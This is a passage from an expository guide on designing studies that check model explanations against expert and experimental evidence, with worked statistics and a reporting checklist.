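Most researchers compare attributions with a catalogue of known binding sites, which is much cheaper than editing DNA. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, made this comparison for five proteins with five explanation methods and three models. For two of the proteins, SP1 and TBP, the highest-scoring stretch almost never overlapped the known site. Zhou and colleagues counted this as a failure of the explanations, which they thought were skewed by the overall mix of bases.

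Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, trained their own models for the same proteins and reached a different diagnosis. Their TBP model gave completely random DNA an average score of 0.983, higher than the 0.745 it gave to real binding regions. The SP1 model did much the same. These models could evidently give a high score without the binding site, so even a perfectly faithful attribution might have had no reason to highlight it. (Random DNA is unlike the training data, so its exact score means little.)

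A catalogue of sites cannot distinguish between these diagnoses, because the highlighted stretch misses the site in both cases. Changing the site in both the model's input and the cell could distinguish them. If TBP stopped binding in the cell but the model's prediction hardly changed, the model would be wrong and the attribution's low score for the site would be correct.

### Cost, selection and unrepeatable events

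Laboratory tests of explanations are rare. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to classify 3,575 genomics papers published between 2010 and 2025 that used explanation methods. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, had tested an explanation in the laboratory, and nearly half relied on judging whether the explanation made sense. The model's classifications agreed with a manual check of 100 papers 98% of the time.

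Cost also affects which explanations get tested. Avsec and colleagues say that models like theirs let researchers save gene editing for "the most interesting and promising observations". Testing only these is a good way to make discoveries but a poor way to measure reliability. Suppose a method produces 1,000 explanations, and 9 of the 10 highest-scoring ones are right but only 396 of the other 990 are. A laboratory that tests the top 10 will find that 90% are correct, although only about 41% of the whole set is. Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing targets at random across the whole range of scores. Low-scoring sites are especially worth including because only they can show what the explanation missed.

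Experiments can also improve the model. Nagai and colleagues note that models that predict accurately for natural DNA can behave inconsistently when the DNA is mutated, and they propose adding the results of targeted experiments to the training data. However, mutations used in training can no longer serve as an independent test of the model's explanations.

In other fields, researchers cannot run the decisive experiment. Nobody can repeat the Christchurch earthquake of February 2011 with looser soil under site 2639, or repeat a winter at Weissfluhjoch without its weak snow layer. Engineers can shake a tank of sand in a laboratory, which tests whether density affects liquefaction but not whether density protected that site. The closest substitute is a natural comparison like the one at Avondale, where two earthquakes of different strength shook the same ground. Researchers have to wait for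 such comparisons and cannot choose which condition will change.

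## How to design a validation study

A validation study compares explanations with reference evidence and reports how well they match. Many of the faults in the earlier cases arose before the comparison, so most of the steps below come before it.

An invented landslide study illustrates the steps. A model predicts how likely each slope is to fail, and SHAP assigns each input a score for its contribution to each prediction. Separately, engineers have investigated 200 landslides and recorded the main cause of each: heavy rain (80), river undercutting (50), road cutting (40) or leaking drains (30).

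### 1. State the claim

The claim that "SHAP explains the model well" is too vague to test. A testable version is that, for investigated landslides in this region, the factor that most raises the predicted risk above that of an average slope matches the recorded cause more often than always guessing the same cause would. This version specifies the baseline, the reference evidence and the result to beat. It also helps researchers spot comparisons that cannot work. For example, if the model has no input for drains, its explanations cannot identify a leaking drain as the cause.

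The claim a study tests should fit the explanation's intended use. *CLIX-M*, a 14-item checklist for explanations in medical software, lists purpose first for this reason (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*).

### 2. Choose evidence independent of the training data

The Swiss forecasters' approval of the model was weak evidence because the model had been trained largely on their own danger levels. For the same reason, the landslide team should keep the 200 investigated cases out of the training data and check that the investigators never saw the model's output.

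Even separate cases become less independent if researchers use them to choose settings. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) studied a network that classifies heart recordings as normal or abnormal. A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) has 12 traces, which CineECG converts into a path through a three-dimensional model of the heart. The team set aside 20 recordings from separate patients, and two cardiologists marked the parts that mattered. Attributions projected onto the CineECG path matched the marks with a Dice score of 0.56, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary traces. Dice is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match.

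The team chose the explanation method, the processing of its scores and the cut-off for highlighting on the same 20 recordings it used for evaluation. It tried 24 combinations of source, method and processing for CineECG and 12 for the ordinary traces, each with about 100 cut-offs. Picking the best of many results inflates the score, and CineECG had twice as many combinations to pick from. Choosing the settings on other recordings would have avoided this.

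### 3. Record expectations first

Before seeing any explanations, experts should write down which factors they expect to matter, in which direction, and what result would count against the claim. People who look for evidence after seeing an explanation will often find support for it. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of blood-sugar prediction, reversed part of this order by using a targeted literature review to support a body-temperature threshold of 36°C that the model had already produced.

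A recorded expectation is most useful when it includes a number. In *AI-based detection of temporal changes in MR-Linac images*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell which of two prostate scans came first during a course of radiotherapy. They expected it to do no better than guessing on pairs of scans taken before any radiation. It was right on 39% of these pairs (95% interval 34% to 45%). Guessing would give 50%, so the network was wrong more often than chance would explain. It must be responding to something other than radiation that differs consistently between the two scans. The team, however, treated the low score as a sign that the network detects the effects of radiation.

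The team should also group correlated inputs at this stage. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) warns that such inputs can split the credit for a prediction and obscure the real signal. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) tested grouping on artificial data with three blocks of correlated inputs, where the blocks' order of importance was known. When the scores were averaged within each block, both SHAP and the paper's own method ranked the blocks correctly.

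The way the team combines scores can change which factor ranks first. Suppose one-day, three-day and seven-day rainfall each score 0.2 and river undercutting scores 0.3. Undercutting ranks first if the team keeps the rainfall scores separate or averages them, but rainfall ranks first, with 0.6, if the team adds them. Adding suits the landslide claim, which is about the total contribution of rain. The team should choose the method in advance, because afterwards it could pick whichever one agreed with the engineers.

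### 4. Blind the experts

The two cardiologists in the CineECG study saw each patient's recordings and heart rate, but not the original diagnosis or the network's prediction, so the prediction could not have influenced which parts of the heartbeat they marked. They marked stretches 25 or 50 milliseconds long, which the team then compared with the attributions.

Asking experts to rate finished heatmaps is quicker but gives weaker evidence, because they see the model's suggestion before forming their own view. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues had a blinded radiologist rate 150 heatmaps from each of two models. The radiologist judged that 136 of the new model's heatmaps highlighted the right slice of the scan, compared with 37 of the older model's. But the older model's heatmaps were often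 spread over many slices while the new model's were concentrated, so the radiologist might have been able to tell them apart despite the blinding.

In a different design, Park and colleagues had a radiologist with more than 15 years of experience put pairs of full scans in order, then repeat the task with only the regions that the network's heatmap had highlighted. The radiologist did not see the heatmap itself.

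| Who ordered the scans | What they saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Full scans | 95% |
| Radiologist | Full scans | 82% |
| Radiologist | Highlighted regions only | 72% |
| Guessing | Nothing | 50% |

The highlighted regions contained useful information, but the network may not have used the same information. The radiologist relied mainly on the prostate becoming larger and darker, whereas the heatmaps peaked most often in the bladder and the pubic symphysis, the joint at the front of the pelvis. A third reading, with randomly chosen regions of the same size, would have shown whether the highlighted regions were more informative than others. Mixing the full and restricted scans would also have prevented the radiologist from remembering cases from the first round.

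### 5. Measure the experts' agreement

The chest X-ray benchmark had a human score for comparison because a second group of radiologists repeated the task. The CineECG study used two cardiologists but reported no figure for how closely their marks matched, so it is hard to tell whether 0.56 is poor or about as good as a cardiologist would do. Müller-Franzes and colleagues used only one rater and acknowledge that more would have made the evaluation more robust.

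In the landslide study, a second engineer reads each case file with the conclusion removed and names the recorded cause 70% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If both engineers name the four causes in the proportions given above, chance agreement is 28.5%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.285)/(1 − 0.285) = 0.58. Two experts do not both need to read every case, but they should read enough of the same cases to give a stable figure.

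### 6. Add negative controls

Studies of medical heatmaps have used random regions and shuffled outlines as controls. The CineECG study shows how an overlap score can mislead without a control. Its best Dice score was 0.56. A useless attribution that highlighted the whole recording would get the same score if the cardiologists had marked 39% of it, and the study does not report what share they marked. One set of attributions had a Dice score of 0.49 even though its rank correlation with the marks was only 0.03.

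The control should imitate the easiest way to get a good score. In the study by Müller-Franzes and colleagues, the new model's heatmaps highlighted the correct slice in 47 of 50 knee scans but the core of the tear in only 3. Knee cartilage lies in much the same slices in every patient, so the control should be a heatmap that always highlights those slices.

Expert reviews need controls too. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) describes a study of an inherited heart disease in which a model suggested genes and pairs of genes that might act together. Biologists reviewed these suggestions mixed with middle-ranked and random ones, without knowing which were which. If they had found the random pairs equally convincing, their approval of the top pairs would have been weak evidence.

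An untrained model can serve as a control for patterns that come from the data. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) extracted features from the weather network GraphCast and from a copy with random weights. Features from both had daily and seasonal peaks, so a meteorologist could learn little about what GraphCast had been trained to do by recognising the seasons in a feature. But the trained network's features corresponded much better to actual weather phenomena.

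### 7. Test faithfulness separately

A validation study needs to test faithfulness and report the result separately from expert review. In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025), researchers removed the highest-scoring parts of radar images to see how fast the rain forecasts got worse, and separately discussed example explanations with outside experts.

Lago and colleagues describe another test, which replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. A faithful explanation should then change.

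Park and colleagues also removed parts of the scans, with these results:

| Input to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full scans | 95% |
| Prostate and bladder blanked out | 90% |
| Boxes around both organs blanked out | 75% |
| Prostate only | 92% |
| Shape of the prostate only | 90% |
| Shape of the bladder only | 74% |

Blanking out the organs reduced the network's performance only slightly, probably because the holes still showed the organs' shapes. Covering the organs with boxes hid the shapes but also removed more of the surrounding tissue. Placing boxes of the same size elsewhere would have separated these two effects. Such tests should use the original trained network throughout, since a network retrained on shapes could learn to use them even if the original had not.

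The landslide team can run a simple version of this test. If SHAP ranks rainfall as the top factor, replacing the site's rainfall with values typical of similar slopes should lower the predicted risk more than replacing any other factor.

### 8. Repeat with equally accurate models

Accurate models can have conflicting explanations, as the two landslide models did for relief. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that many models can fit the same data equally well, so even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only an arbitrary one of those models.

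*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls the resulting risk "explanation hackability", because a researcher could choose the model whose explanation supports a preferred conclusion without losing accuracy. To measure it, the paper finds the input that ranks as important in the most models, then subtracts that share of models from 1. Suppose the landslide team trains 20 models of nearly equal accuracy, and that input is among the top three in 14 of them. The measure is then 1 − 14/20 = 0.3. This test is lenient because the models may disagree far more about every other input.

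The team should measure how closely the explanations from each of the 20 models match the recorded causes, and publish the range. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier research that importance scores are better reported as a range than as a single value.

### 9. Investigate every mismatch

A mismatch can come from the explanation method, the model, the data or the reference evidence. Park and colleagues found that their heatmaps peaked in the pubic symphysis in 19% of cases, although little is known about how radiation affects that joint. They suggest that the network may use the joint for context. Blanking it out separately would show whether the predictions depend on it.

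The CineECG attributions agreed better with the cardiologists' marks when the network's diagnosis differed from theirs (0.57) than when it was the same (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues infer that the network can find the right part of the heartbeat and still misclassify it. With 20 recordings, the difference could be noise. If the difference is real, a good match with the marks is weak evidence of why the network reached its answer.

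Reviewing only the mismatches biases the results. If the engineers reopen only the landslide files where SHAP disagreed with them and correct some of the causes, agreement can only rise. They should also review a similar number of matches, without knowing which files matched.

### What 46% agreement means

Suppose SHAP's top factor matches the recorded cause in 92 of the 200 landslides, or 46%. Always naming heavy rain, the most common cause, would match 80, or 40%.

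| | Fixed guess right | Fixed guess wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP right | 52 | 40 | 92 |
| SHAP wrong | 28 | 80 | 108 |
| **Total** | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The 52 cases that both got right and the 80 that both got wrong cannot show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 68:

$$\frac{(40-28)^2}{40+28} = \frac{144}{68} \approx 2.1$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.15, meaning that if SHAP and the fixed guess were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur in about 15% of such studies. The 95% interval for SHAP's lead runs from about −2 to +14 percentage points. If the true lead is 6 points, the team would need roughly 740 landslides for an 80% chance of detecting it. The team would need more if many of the landslides came from the same few storms, because those cases are not independent.

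The second engineer's 70% is the ceiling. SHAP scores 6 points above the fixed guess, which is a fifth of the 30-point gap between the fixed guess and the engineer.

Reporting "46% agreement with experts" would hide all of this. Readers who notice that there are four causes may compare 46% with the 25% expected by chance and be impressed. Others may compare it with 100% and dismiss the method, even though no engineer could have raised its agreement much above 70%. The phrase also wrongly suggests that experts reviewed the explanations and approved 46% of them.

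A shuffled control can show whether SHAP's answers contain information about individual slopes, which the fixed guess cannot. Suppose SHAP names rain 90 times, undercutting 50, road cutting 35 and drains 25. Assigning those answers to the landslides at random would produce about 59 matches on average, and almost never as many as SHAP's 92. SHAP's answers therefore do contain information about individual slopes, even though the study cannot show that they beat the fixed guess overall. They may still be useful for finding the less common causes, since SHAP identified 40 of those 120 cases and the fixed guess can never identify any.

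### Written explanations and AI judges

Language models explain their answers in sentences, which are slow for experts to grade. For *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) had experts write criteria once for each of seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, then used a language model as the judge. The judge splits an explanation into claims and gives zero to any that the case data do not support. It groups the rest by criterion and scores each group 1, 0.5 or 0. Each claim takes the highest score among its groups, and the final score is the average over all claims.

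An invented explanation for a high risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, lists a high temperature, a fast heart rate, a distressed appearance and arrival on a Sunday. The first two claims together meet a criterion that requires two abnormal signs, so each scores 1. The patient's record does not mention distress, and no criterion concerns the day of the week, so the other two score 0. The explanation scores 0.5, the average of the four.

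Across six models and four ways of prompting them, average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis and from 0.66 to 0.92 for recognising emotions in text. Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between these scores and accuracy. They calculated that 100 cases per task give an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so the study could easily have missed a weak link. T-FIX also measures only how plausible an explanation is, not whether it reflects what led the model to its answer.

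An AI system drafted each list of criteria from the literature, and the experts left about 90% of the entries unchanged, so the criteria may not be entirely the experts' own. The drafts may have been good, or the experts may have anchored on them. Asking one expert per task to write a list from scratch would help show which.

Havaldar and colleagues checked the judge on 35 explanations. The annotators, machine-learning PhD students who had co-written the paper, rated its alignment scores 92% accurate, but the kappa between annotators was only 0.41. Both figures can be right because annotators can accept most of the scores but disagree about which ones are wrong. For example, if two people each reject 8 of 100 scores and only 4 of the rejections coincide, they agree on 92% of the scores, but kappa is 0.46. The annotators were also not blind, since they were reviewing the judge's scores. A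 stronger check would have domain experts score the explanations themselves before seeing the judge's scores.

The choice of AI judge can also change the rankings. For explanations of safe and unsafe areas in gallbladder surgery, one judge ranked GPT-5.2-Pro first of six models, another ranked it second, and GPT-5-mini, the judge used for the main results, ranked it last. Havaldar and colleagues describe the rankings as largely consistent, which is true for some models but not for GPT-5.2-Pro. A study that uses an AI judge should use at least two from different developers and include some false or irrelevant claims to test whether the judges detect them.

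### Two published schemes

Lago and colleagues put such tests in order in their framework for medical imaging, first released in 2025, as do Sanchez and Yu in the TRUST scheme they proposed in 2026.

| Stage | Lago and colleagues | Sanchez and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Similar images get similar explanations | The model is accurate, and the explanation is faithful and relevant to the task |
| 2 | The explanation matches expert markings | Independent experts review it, ideally blind and with negative controls |
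| 3 | The explanation is faithful | It is stable and means the same to everyone involved |
| 4 | It helps clinicians work better or faster | It works across dozens of datasets and tasks |
| 5 | | New experiments or trials confirm what it suggests |

The frameworks differ mainly in where they place faithfulness. Lago and colleagues put it after plausibility, so a study following their order could discard the heatmap that exposed the background shortcut. Sanchez and Yu require it from the start, which is better for anyone checking a model. The fourth stage of the imaging framework is valuable for a finished medical product because it measures whether clinicians do better with the explanation than without it. TRUST includes relevance but has no stage for that comparison.

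Neither scheme has had a demanding trial. Lago and colleagues demonstrated the first three stages on 150 synthetic mammograms, where they knew the exact position of every lesion, and left the pass marks to be set for each application. Sanchez and Yu graded four methods, all of which Yu had helped to develop. Iterative random forests, the method that had inspired the scheme, received the best grades. Its "robust" grade for the fifth stage rests partly on 20 suggested interactions in fruit flies, 80% of which matched experiments already in the literature. This is useful support, but not a new experimental test. In the heart-disease study, laboratory tests confirmed four of five suggestions, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

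### A short reporting checklist

*CLIX-M* covers medical software in more detail. For a study in any field, the report should include:

1. The claim, the intended use and the baseline of the attributions.
2. The source of the reference evidence, and any overlap with the training data or labels.
3. The expectations and input groups, with the date on which the team fixed them.
4. The number of experts, what they could see, and how well they agreed.
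5. Scores for the explanations, the negative controls and the experts on the same scale, with intervals.
6. Every setting the team tried, and the cases it used to choose among them.
7. A separate faithfulness result, with its own control.
8. The range of results across equally accurate models.
9. The name and version of any AI judge, and its agreement with blinded experts.
10. The mismatches, with the likely source of each and a count of those still unexplained.
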